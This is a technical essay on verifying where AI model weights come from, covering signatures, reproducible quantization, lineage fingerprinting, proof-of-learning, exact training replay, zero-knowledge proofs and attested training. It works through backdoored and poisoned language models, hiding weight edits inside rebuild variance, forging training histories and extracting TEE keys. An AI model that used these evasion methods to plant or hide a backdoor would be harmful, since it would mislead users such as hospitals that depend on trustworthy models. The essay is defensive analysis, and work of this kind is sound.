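A valid signature proves that the files match the manifest and that someone in control of a particular key or account signed it. A log entry also shows roughly when they signed. The signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that the training was uncompromised, and a developer could sign a backdoored model without knowing it.

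| What went wrong | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| An intruder at the hub replaces the weights after signing | Yes |
| Someone edits a chat template listed in the manifest | Yes |
| Someone edits a chat template missing from the manifest | No |
| An impostor signs an altered copy under a similar name | Only if the user expects the right identity |
| A thief signs with the publisher's key or account | No, though a log may contain an unexpected entry |
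| An insider alters the weights before signing | No |
| Poisoned web text takes hold during training | No |
| The developer plants a backdoor | No |

Google says that signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use guarantees that users can trust it, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover malicious insiders or developers. Even on perfectly secure infrastructure, a model will be trained on poisoned text if the dataset contains it. Meiklejohn and colleagues more modestly describe signing as a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity".

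A valid signature traces a model to the account that signed it, but that account may have been opened under a false name. This weakens Google's 2023 argument that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT because the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. Signatures are therefore most useful when the signer has a reputation to lose.

### Signed claims about how a model was made

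The core of an OpenSSF signature is a statement in the in-toto format, which has a subject (the files and their hashes) and a predicate (a claim about them). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that an envelope holds the statement and its signature together, so they don't need separate files. The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the certificate or public key a user needs to check the signature. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends the same envelope and statement formats for other claims, including build records and bills of materials.

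SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built. Its levels indicate how hard the record would be to fake. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record of the build. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the people whose builds it runs.

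The download page for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a program for comparing models, has a record of this kind. It identifies the exact version of the source code, the script that built the package and the hosted service that ran the script. A suspicious user can use the record to find the source code and read it. The matching log entry is numbered above 1.4 billion, so publishers need software to watch for signatures in their name.

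Large language models are much harder to cover. In its 2023 proposal, Google said that SLSA could deal with attacks that signing misses, such as a compromised training process or code repository. But the build services it listed were a simple option only for models trained without graphics processors or similar chips, which excludes nearly every model in use. Google also said that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. SLSA Level 3 is convincing when a separate company runs the build service, but a developer that trains on its own cluster would be vouching for itself. Hardware that reports which code it ran may reduce the need to trust the developer.

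Linked attestations would help the hospital even without SLSA's higher levels. The firm that fine-tuned the model on medical text could sign a statement listing the hashes of the weights it started from and the weights it produced. If the first hash matched the one in the original developer's signed manifest, the hospital would know which model the firm claimed to have used. The hospital would still have to trust that the firm did the fine-tuning as described.

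### Who signs

According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Another NVIDIA page, on development practices, describes signing every model as an eventual goal, so some models may have been unsigned when it was written.

The catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1, which carries a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. Its signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not that they match what Meta trained. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's own services. An intruder who controlled all three downloads could replace them together, so a careful user would get the certificate from a separate source or keep an old copy of it.

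Signing is rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and signing one ties the change to a person's key. Only two verified organisations had repositories with signed commits. The more recent figure from Meiklejohn and colleagues is under 2% of models. Both figures cover only the hub's own signing option, so they don't measure how many publishers use OpenSSF's newer format.

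Even those few signatures were hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the hub's own display of whether a signature was valid. That display offers little protection if an attacker has broken into the hub.

A signature also does nothing until a user checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that producers have begun to sign models, but that checking the signature is still a manual step when a server downloads a model to run. Software exists that refuses unsigned models on arrival.

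### The compressed copy

Suppose the original developer and the medical firm both sign their weights, but the hospital runs a version that a third party compressed to four bits per weight. Compression changes nearly every byte, so the hospital's file matches neither manifest.

The hospital could check its file by repeating the compression, as Liu and Tsai did for the seven files they rebuilt. All seven came from one publisher, which disclosed more than most, but Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one from its model card alone. For the other six, they had to supply two details that the cards left out.

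The first was the recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard setting, but the publisher had stored some parts of the model at higher precision than the standard preset uses. For one small model, the researchers couldn't rebuild any of the 23 published versions from their labels, but could rebuild all of them once they had the recipe.

The second was a compiler setting for calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end, so the results can differ in the last digit. When two scales for a block of weights are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the converter picks, and so can change the block's stored codes. With default settings, two ordinary computers produced different files for three of four compression formats. When the researchers turned off single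 rounding, all four matched.

That change made almost no difference to quality. The test model's perplexity was 10.750 instead of 10.744. But the change was not the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use, and a proposal to make it the default was still open in September 2026.

Liu and Tsai also recomputed, from the same sample text, the statistics that guide some conversions. They got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors (blocks of weights) in the resulting file. The publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, and none of their rebuilds matched it.

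Accepting a close match instead could let an attacker hide changes to the model. Untampered rebuilds of a model with about 1.5 billion weights differed in only around 0.22% of them, and Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could hide about two million small edits in that variation. They also made tiny changes to the numbers for a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the changes.

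Checking a random sample of the file works badly too. If an attacker altered m of its N blocks and the user rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are bad, the user must check around 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is bad, the user must check 95% of the file.

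Liu and Tsai therefore propose exact rebuilding. The party that compresses the model would sign a manifest containing the hash of the input weights, the recipe, the statistics, the build environment, and the tokenizer and template. To spare users the work, independent volunteers would repeat the compression and publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest volunteer could alert users to a mismatch. Debian, a free operating system, already reproduces over 96% of its packages byte for byte in similar tests.

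This would catch a backdoor that a third party added during compression, but not one already in the input weights, even if it becomes active only after quantization. Liu and Tsai ran published code for a quantization-activated attack on a small model and could not get it to work, which is weak evidence that the attack is difficult.

If the medical firm publishes signed full-precision weights, the hospital can check the signature and compress the model itself, which is simpler than waiting for volunteers. Liu and Tsai did their conversions on an Apple M4 computer and a workstation, with models of up to 14 billion weights. By doing its own compression, the hospital would depend on two model suppliers instead of three, and on llama.cpp, which it may need anyway to run the file.

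### Unsigned models and family resemblance

Most publishers don't sign their models, so a user may have only the model card's claim about which model a file was made from. Researchers can test that claim by comparing weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy stays close to its parent.

Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit in 2026 to automate the comparison. The program first checks the models' configuration files. If these are inconclusive, it compares five features of the weights. In the table below, an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

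| Signal | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How close selected tokens' embeddings are to one another within each model |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of embedding sizes, which reflects how common words were in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small normalisation layers that fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer |
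| Weight-value cosine | Weights in matching layers, where separately trained models show almost no correlation |

Each signal gives a similarity sᵢ, and the program combines them as:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the importance of signal i. It leaves out any signal it can't compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. It can also search a database of about 150 base models for a likely parent.

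Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which means the program missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four, but that explanation fits the missed pairs better than the false match.

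These figures are probably optimistic. According to the program's documentation, Cisco weighted each signal using a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same pairs that produced these figures. A fair test would use different pairs.

The configuration check is another weakness. If two configuration files match closely enough, the program reports a confirmed match and ignores the weight score. Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently, and anyone can copy a configuration file. The documentation describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

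The hospital could use the program to test whether its file descends from the model named on the card. This would expose a publisher who had substituted an unrelated model, provided the configuration files also differed. It would not expose a backdoor, because the signals are useful only if they survive fine-tuning, and so a malicious fine-tune looks like any other member of the family. BadSeek, which slightly changes one layer of the genuine Qwen model, should match it almost perfectly.

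### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief who steals a publisher's private key can sign a tampered model, and every user's check will succeed. The publisher can revoke the key by announcing that nobody should trust it, but this protects only the users whose software receives the announcement. If the hospital has cut its server off from the internet, the server's list of revoked keys is only as recent as its last manual update.

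Revoking a key also casts doubt on the legitimate models that the publisher signed with it. Users want to keep accepting signatures from before the theft, but a thief can put any date on a new one. A log entry solves this because the log's operator sets the time. The publisher still has to work out when the theft happened, which may be difficult if nobody noticed it for months.

Sigstore doesn't rely on a long-lived key that could be stolen, so a thief needs control of the account or automated system that the publisher signs with. The leaked Hugging Face tokens mentioned earlier would let a thief replace files on the hub but not sign them, as long as the publisher used a separate account for signing. A thief who took over the signing account would receive genuine certificates, and the publisher's best chance of noticing would be to check the log.

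Recovering the account stops new signatures but does not cancel the old ones. The certificate has already expired, and Sigstore's signatures are meant to remain checkable after that. The tampered model will keep passing the check unless the publisher circulates the model's hash and users' software rejects that hash. The same is true of an honestly signed model that later turns out to have a backdoor. The hospital would get such a warning in time only if someone there had recorded the file's hash and was still reading the publisher's notices.

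## Proving how a model was trained

A signed statement about how a model was trained is still only a claim. Huynh and Hardouin describe the problem of checking such a claim in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, an article for Mithril Security, the company that made PoisonGPT. In their example, Alice says that she produced model M by running training code C on dataset D, and Bob needs a way to check that she did.

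If Alice gives Bob both C and D, he can repeat the training. If he gets exactly M, her claim is almost certainly true, because a different program or dataset would be extremely unlikely to produce the same billions of numbers.

This approach works for much ordinary software. In a reproducible build, a user rebuilds a program from its published source code in a controlled environment and compares the result with the original bit by bit, as Debian does for most of its packages. Zingg and colleagues point out that language models have no practical equivalent. Bob will usually get slightly different weights even if Alice is honest, so a mismatch doesn't show that she lied. Huynh and Hardouin call such claims "non-falsifiable". Developers can't prove that they used a clean dataset, and no one can refute a developer who falsely names a reputable one.

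### Why rerunning the training usually fails

Computers do most training arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so nearly every addition involves rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

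Training consists largely of very long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum across thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial results. Some programs add these in whatever order they become ready, so the same machine can give different answers on two runs. Others use an order that stays the same between runs but changes with the number of processors or the type of chip. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in the last digit affects every later step.

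In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that running the same 8-billion-weight model on four processors instead of two changed some of its predicted tokens, before any training. With MXFP4, a four-bit number format that makes training cheaper, about 18 times as many tokens changed as with a standard 16-bit format. Training may therefore become harder to reproduce as developers adopt such formats.

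Even with an exact match guaranteed, Bob would have to pay for the training again, which would cost more than any hospital would spend to check a free download. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate of $5 million for reproducing Llama 65B, an older Meta model. The main pretraining run for Olmo 3's larger model took about 977,000 processor-hours.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a full rerun, and each one requires Bob to trust something different.

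| Method | What Bob checks | What he has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled retraining | Parts of the run lead to roughly the recorded weights | Whoever does the retraining, and the parts nobody retrained |
| Exact replay | Individual steps lead to exactly the recorded weights | People who replay the steps that he doesn't, and the replay software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A short mathematical proof | Assumptions in cryptography |
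| Attested training | A report signed by the processor | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |

### Making training repeatable

Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. When a run suddenly goes wrong, engineers can find the cause more easily if they can replay the same step and get the same result.

PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, has a deterministic mode that replaces unpredictable operations with repeatable ones. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. Adding numbers in a fixed order can also be slow, because some parts of the processor must wait for others. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and its improved scheduling makes one of the affected calculations up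 to 1.28 times faster. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of only 2% for Megatron Core, a training library.

At least one frontier developer already trains models deterministically. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this with "minimal performance overhead". In one calculation, many parts of a processor usually add to a shared total in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek instead gives each part its own total and then combines the totals in a fixed order.

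DeepSeek presents this mainly as a tool for debugging and for keeping training consistent with later use of the model. Because the company doesn't publish its training data, Bob can't rerun the training. An auditor with access to the data might be able to, but would probably need the same type of hardware. Bob usually needs reproducibility, which *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from determinism. Determinism means getting the same result again on the same machine, and reproducibility means getting it on different machines too.

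*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". The overheads it gives are mostly for running a finished model. Making one 8-billion-weight model repeatable initially reduced its throughput by about 61.5%, and later software cut that loss to about 34%. Training also involves calculating weight updates and combining them across many machines, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead Alice would face.

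### Retraining parts of the run

In proof-of-learning, a method proposed in 2021, Alice saves checkpoints during training and records which data she used between them. Bob picks two neighbouring checkpoints and trains from the first. If he gets weights W′ and Alice recorded W, he accepts that part of the run when

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance that allows for rounding differences.

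A forger can exploit the tolerance. Suppose Alice has a backdoored model M and wants to fake a training history that hides the backdoor. She picks random starting weights and places fake checkpoints along a straight line from there to M, each slightly less than δ from the last. She then claims to have used a very low learning rate. When Bob retrains from one checkpoint, the weights barely change, so his result is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. If the line has length L, Alice needs only about L/δ checkpoints, and she never has to run the training she describes.

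Bob could reject implausibly low learning rates, but he would need a reliable way to tell which training histories are plausible. Zingg and colleagues consider proof-of-learning too fragile to provide sufficient guarantees, citing Congyu Fang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

Huynh and Hardouin describe a related approach from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud. A verifier retrains short segments between checkpoints and tests whether the model memorised the data the developer listed.

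Retraining only some segments saves money but can miss tampering. Suppose Alice divides her run into 1,000 segments and Bob retrains 50 of them, chosen at random. If she altered m segments, the chance that he picks at least one is

P = 1 − C(1000 − m, 50) / C(1000, 50)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Altered segments | Chance that Bob retrains at least one |
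|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

To have a 95% chance of picking an altered segment, Bob would need to retrain about 260 segments if Alice altered ten, and 950 if she altered one. Even retraining 5% of Olmo 3's main run would take around 49,000 processor-hours.

This method is good at catching a developer who faked much of a run, but a poisoner might need only one segment. The company Gensyn trained its OPEN-1B model in 80,957 steps, so a segment covering a thousandth of the run would be about 81 steps. An attacker could fit the 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues into that segment by adding about three per step, and they would make up roughly 0.1% of its text. Bob would have a 5% chance of retraining that segment, and even then the change in the weights might fall within his tolerance.

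Later training on clean text might weaken the backdoor, so an attacker would do better to poison one of the last segments. Bob should always check the last segments and a random sample of the rest. Alice has to publish the hashes of all her checkpoints before she learns which segments Bob will check. Otherwise she could prepare an honest-looking history for only those segments.

The memorisation test takes less compute because it doesn't involve retraining. A model tends to predict text unusually well if it was recently trained on that text. Bob takes a random sample of the documents that Alice listed for a segment and tests whether the checkpoint predicts them better than expected for a model that hadn't trained on them. If almost all of them pass, Alice probably used nearly all of the data on her list.

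But Bob can't test for documents that Alice left off the list, because he doesn't know what they contain. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that it is still difficult to confirm that a developer didn't add a tiny amount of extra data, and Donaghy and colleagues make the same criticism.

### Replaying steps exactly

Bob wouldn't need a tolerance if he could reproduce every step bit for bit. He could then reject any difference, including one caused by a single extra document.

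*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to do this on different types of graphics processor. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the small differences between machines. Occasionally, a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two machines round it differently. For example, Alice's processor might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while Bob's gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. Alice therefore records which way she rounded in close cases, and Bob follows her record. The method gave exact matches on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

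Gensyn reached 1.61 billion weights by making every machine perform the same arithmetic in the same order, instead of recording rounding decisions. Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several causes of differing results between NVIDIA graphics processors, Apple chips and ordinary processors.

| What can differ | Why it differs | Gensyn's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | Chips add the numbers in different orders | One order on every chip |
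| Calculations of the form a × b + c | Some chips round once and others twice | Always round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple chips replace them with zero, while others keep them by default | Replace them with zero on every chip |
| Random numbers | Chips produce different sequences from the same seed | Calculate each number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Order of the training data | It changes with the number of processors | One sequence for any number of processors |

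To replay a step, one machine does the work of each of the 48 original processors in turn. It combines their results in the order the original cluster used, updates the weights and compares the outcome with the published record. Gensyn released the dataset, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. To check a step between two checkpoints, Bob would presumably have to replay from the earlier one.

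Judging by Gensyn's speed measurements, one of the H100 processors it used for training would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two years and five months to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

Bob has to trust the volunteers who check the steps he doesn't. A volunteer could approve a step without replaying it, and Bob wouldn't know unless he replayed it himself. False alarms are less of a problem, because anyone can resolve them by replaying the disputed step. If at least one honest person replays each step and reports any mismatch, a dishonest developer can't hide one.

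Bob also depends on Gensyn's software. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps, their library of reproducible operations, proprietary. If RepOps contained a fault or malicious code, the original run and the replay could both give the same wrong result. Checking for this would require a careful review of the library or a second version written independently.

The biggest drawback is speed. OPEN-1B's training software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. Those tests didn't include the hashing that Gensyn did after every step of the real run. With hashing, the software was about 6.7 times slower on six machines, instead of 5.2.

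The slowdown also affected the model's quality. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the Allen Institute for AI used for OLMo 2 1B, partly because of the extra cost. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A developer that wants the best model for its money would have a strong reason not to train this way.

The evidence for OPEN-1B also has a gap. The Gensyn team had to restart training several times, and compared hashes whenever it repeated steps. But Rhyner and colleagues note that Gensyn says training can be replayed on a different number of devices and reports no such replay. The public audit will be a better test of the method than Gensyn's own restarts.

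Rhyner and colleagues propose a cheaper way to get identical results on different hardware. They observe that the order of addition matters only if the computer has to round along the way. With MXFP4, the two sets of numbers in a calculation can be written as whole numbers aₖ and bₖ multiplied by a common scale. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold 24 significant binary digits, so the calculation needs no rounding in any order, provided that the scale is within the normal range and

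Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

No partial sum can exceed this total, so every partial sum fits. In the team's tests, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results needed no more than 24 digits. The program uses a quick check to identify results that are certain to be exact, and a slower, exact method for the rest. It skips the check and uses the exact method for calculations that would rarely pass.

With this method, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA processors and got identical results. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, the method increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. Gensyn's slowdown was far greater, although the two teams used different number formats and baselines. The 200-step test was also short, and nobody has yet used the method for a complete public training run and audit.

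### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Bob wouldn't need the training to be repeated. The proof is data that convinces him that Alice performed a calculation correctly, without revealing her private inputs. Alice expresses the training as a very large set of equations, commits to all the numbers in them, and proves that the equations hold. To fake the proof, she would have to break a cryptographic assumption, for example by finding two different inputs with the same hash. Bob doesn't have to trust a retrainer or a chip maker, but someone still has to check that the equations match the training code.

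The problem is the amount of work for Alice. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that changes far fewer numbers than ordinary training. LoRA leaves a matrix of original weights W unchanged and learns a small addition to it, roughly

W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers.

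Even with LoRA, the researchers had to simplify the arithmetic. They replaced floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones and used lookup tables for some functions, which raised the fine-tuned model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. Proving each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with 2,048 tokens and r set to 8 or 16. At that rate, a 10,000-step fine-tune would take 47 to 87 hours to prove. The system combines the proofs into one file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which Bob can check in under 200 milliseconds.

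The proof covers the starting weights, the training procedure and the dataset's published hash-tree root. It can also show that Alice stayed within declared limits on how much data she used from each source. It need not reveal which examples she used, so it would suit a medical firm with confidential patient letters.

These are the researchers' own measurements, and I would treat them with caution. Part of the paper's literature review concerns Wi-Fi sensing, which has little to do with proving how a language model was trained. The results also cover only LoRA fine-tuning. For training in general, Zingg and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for developers to use in practice.

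### Attested training

Alice can also train in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a processor that can report, under the manufacturer's key, which code it ran. Zingg and colleagues describe how this could connect a model to its data and code:

1. When training starts, the processor computes a hash of the code in the TEE and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
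2. The training code records hashes of the data it uses and the weights it produces.
3. Alice publishes a signed report that contains all these hashes.
4. Bob checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

Bob doesn't have to repeat any training, so rounding differences don't matter. If Alice changes the code or data, the report will no longer match what she published.

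*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Intel. The system runs training code in a TEE and produces a signed record for each change to a model. Each record includes the hashes of earlier records, so a user can trace the model back through fine-tuning and data preparation. The system stores the records in a public log that reveals later changes to them.

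The Intel team tested Atlas by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a search-ranking model based on models with about 2 billion weights. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite another team that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in TEEs with an overhead below 10%. These overheads are much lower than those of OPEN-1B or zero-knowledge proofs.

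Atlas relies mainly on the protection in ordinary processors, but developers train large models on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues list support for attesting graphics processors as a remaining difficulty. Zingg and colleagues think this limitation could soon disappear because NVIDIA has added TEE features to its Hopper processors. They say attested training has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

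Huynh and Hardouin suggest using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a computer loads. Each time the computer loads something new, the chip updates a stored value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

The final value depends on every item and on their order, so nobody can later remove an item from the record unnoticed. If the sequence includes the firmware, operating system, training code, data and final weights, the chip can sign a certificate that covers them all. Huynh and Hardouin say that such a certificate would contain "irrefutable proof" of a model's origin. This is too strong, because the chip records what the computer loaded but doesn't stop someone with control of the machine from changing the program in memory later. Mithril Security was developing a product based on this idea.

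A TEE offers better protection while the program runs, but it can still be broken. A side-channel attack uses indirect clues such as timing or power consumption to learn a processor's secrets. An attacker with physical access can tamper with the machine or connect equipment to it. If either attack reveals the key that signs reports, the attacker can forge a report for training that never happened.

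Spoczynski and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from Atlas's scope and assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. This may be reasonable if Alice rents computers from a well-guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring if Alice is the suspect and owns the computers, because she can open them up and take as long as she likes. In 2025 researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. They used inexpensive equipment on a server's memory connection to extract signing keys from machines with Intel's TDX, which Atlas uses.

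Bob also has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine processors and to keep its keys safe. He may still prefer this to trusting Alice, especially if the manufacturer has no interest in her model. The public can check the whole report only if Alice publishes the data, code and weights. If she wants to keep them private, she can show them to an auditor, but Bob then has to trust the auditor too.

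### Poison inside the dataset

Suppose Bob gets a perfect proof that C run on D produced M. If D contains 250 poisoned documents, the proof is still valid. It confirms that M was trained on those documents, but Bob has to find them himself.

The proof would still stop Alice from committing to a clean dataset and secretly training on poisoned text as well, because the clean dataset alone wouldn't produce the released weights. An attacker would have to leave the poison in the dataset, where an auditor might find it. If someone later discovered a poisoned document, Bob could show that the model had trained on it and, with a record like OPEN-1B's, at which step. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases but lets the auditor be certain which ones may be present.

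An attacker could also hide something in C. Zingg and colleagues cite research on attacks that manipulate which examples a model sees and in what order. Each document might be harmless on its own. A proof would confirm that Alice used the published order, but someone would have to read her code and notice that the order was suspicious.

Random seeds present a similar problem. Alice could try thousands of seeds, keep one that produced an order she liked, and publish it as if she had picked it at random. Gensyn used the seed 42, which leaves less room for suspicion because it is a common choice among programmers. Zingg and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard. A developer would first commit to a dataset, then use a public source of random numbers it can't control to decide which examples to train on and in what order. An attacker might then have to add more poison to be sure enough of it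 was used, which could make the poison easier to detect.

For the hospital, the medical fine-tune is the most realistic step to prove, because it took far less training than the original model did. The medical firm could provide an attested report or perhaps a zero-knowledge proof, and the hospital could check that the starting weights matched the original developer's signed release. The hospital would then know how the medical firm had changed the model, but the starting weights could still contain a backdoor from pretraining.

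## Controls at release and in deployment

The hospital cannot rule out a backdoor in its file, but it can limit what a bad file could do and make a later swap hard to hide. The table lists the controls in order, from the file's arrival to its retirement. Zingg and colleagues describe four kinds of adversary: hostile users, outside poisoners, malicious insiders and malicious developers. Each control works against only some of them.

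| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| File format that holds only data | An outsider who hides malware in a redistributed model | Altered weights, whoever altered them |
| Isolated loading | Malware that runs as soon as the file opens | Malware that waits; altered weights |
| Pinned version | An outsider who takes over the publisher's account and swaps the file after approval | Any tampering before approval |
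| Inventory | Nothing directly, but staff can find every affected copy | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Gate before production | An outsider's malware; impostors who lack the expected signature | A malicious developer or insider who signs convincing claims |
| Least privilege | Any adversary, including a hostile user, who needs the model to reach other systems | Harm through the model's ordinary output |
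| Review of updates | An outsider who pushes a bad update from a hijacked account | A malicious developer's update that behaves well in tests |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but an insider risks leaving evidence | Anyone who can edit the logs |
| Rollback | Further harm from a bad update | A backdoor that the older version also contains |
| Decommissioning | An outsider or former employee who finds a forgotten copy or a working access key | Anyone who copied the model earlier |

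### Opening the file

A Pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One of those instructions can call any function the file names, so an attacker can write a file that runs system commands when it is loaded. Safetensors, a safer format for weights, has a header that lists the size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory without running any instructions from the file.

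The hospital's GGUF file also holds only data, but GGUF files usually include a chat template, which many programs interpret as a small script. A bug in the program that reads the file could also let an attacker take over the machine with a malformed file. Some models come with their own Python code, which a safe weight format doesn't protect against. The hospital should refuse such code unless someone has read it.

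Staff can first open the model file on a machine with no network connection, passwords or patient records. Tan and colleagues suggest watching for attempts to reach the network, suspicious new processes and unexpected changes to files. Malware can evade this test by waiting a week or staying inactive when it finds no network. The test also won't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because loading a model doesn't supply the trigger.

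### Keeping track of the approved file

A program that requests a model from a hub by name gets whatever the publisher's account currently offers. If the hospital pins the version, its software requests one exact revision and rejects any file with a different hash. OWASP describes a scenario in which a popular model, WizardLM, is removed and an attacker uploads a fake containing malware and backdoors under the same name. Software with a pinned hash would reject the fake, but the hospital would still need its own stored copy of the genuine file.

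RAND recommends isolating stored weights from outside access and running regular vulnerability scans on the systems that manage them. An administrator at the hospital could still change the stored copy, so someone else should control the list of approved hashes.

According to Help Net Security, companies that download models rarely keep records of how they alter them afterwards. In TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, the founder of an AI company recommends recording the model file's hash, the approved configuration and every later change to fine-tunes, safety filters, prompt templates and the document collections the model consults. He also recommends repeating the integrity checks when the company builds and deploys the system, and after any suspected incident.

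### The promotion gate

Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a check that a model must pass before it enters any environment the organisation trusts. These environments include those used for training and fine-tuning as well as deployment, so the medical firm could have used a gate before it fine-tuned the original developer's weights.

The gate receives the model with claims about how the developer trained it and six further claims about its release.

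| Release claim | What the publisher states | What the hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, hash and, optionally, the signer | Reject a file with a different hash |
| Format | The package uses safe formats and avoids banned ones | Refuse Pickle files |
| Embedded code | Whether it contains custom code, converters or loaders | Send the code to a reviewer |
| Scan results | Findings of malware, file-format and package scans, with tool versions | Repeat scans made with outdated tools |
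| Evaluation | Summary and hashes of basic tests | Compare them with its own tests |
| Deployment needs | Required access to the network, files and graphics processors | Deny all other access |

The gate then works through up to four checks:

1. It checks that the claims have the right structure and that the files can be loaded safely.
2. It verifies any signatures and attestations.
3. It scans software packages and the parts of the files that could run code.
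4. For high-risk models, it can also use reports from security tools that the organisation already runs, such as a record of what happened during isolated loading.

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and writes a machine-readable record of each decision. If evidence is missing, it quarantines the model so a person can investigate.

In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model and tokenizer that have no identified signer and come in a format that can run code. The gate scans the embedded scripts and quarantines the package. Its record lists the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as repackaging the model in an allowed format or supplying a signature. The team may then load the model in isolation, and the gate can block it if it starts unexpected processes or tries to reach the network.

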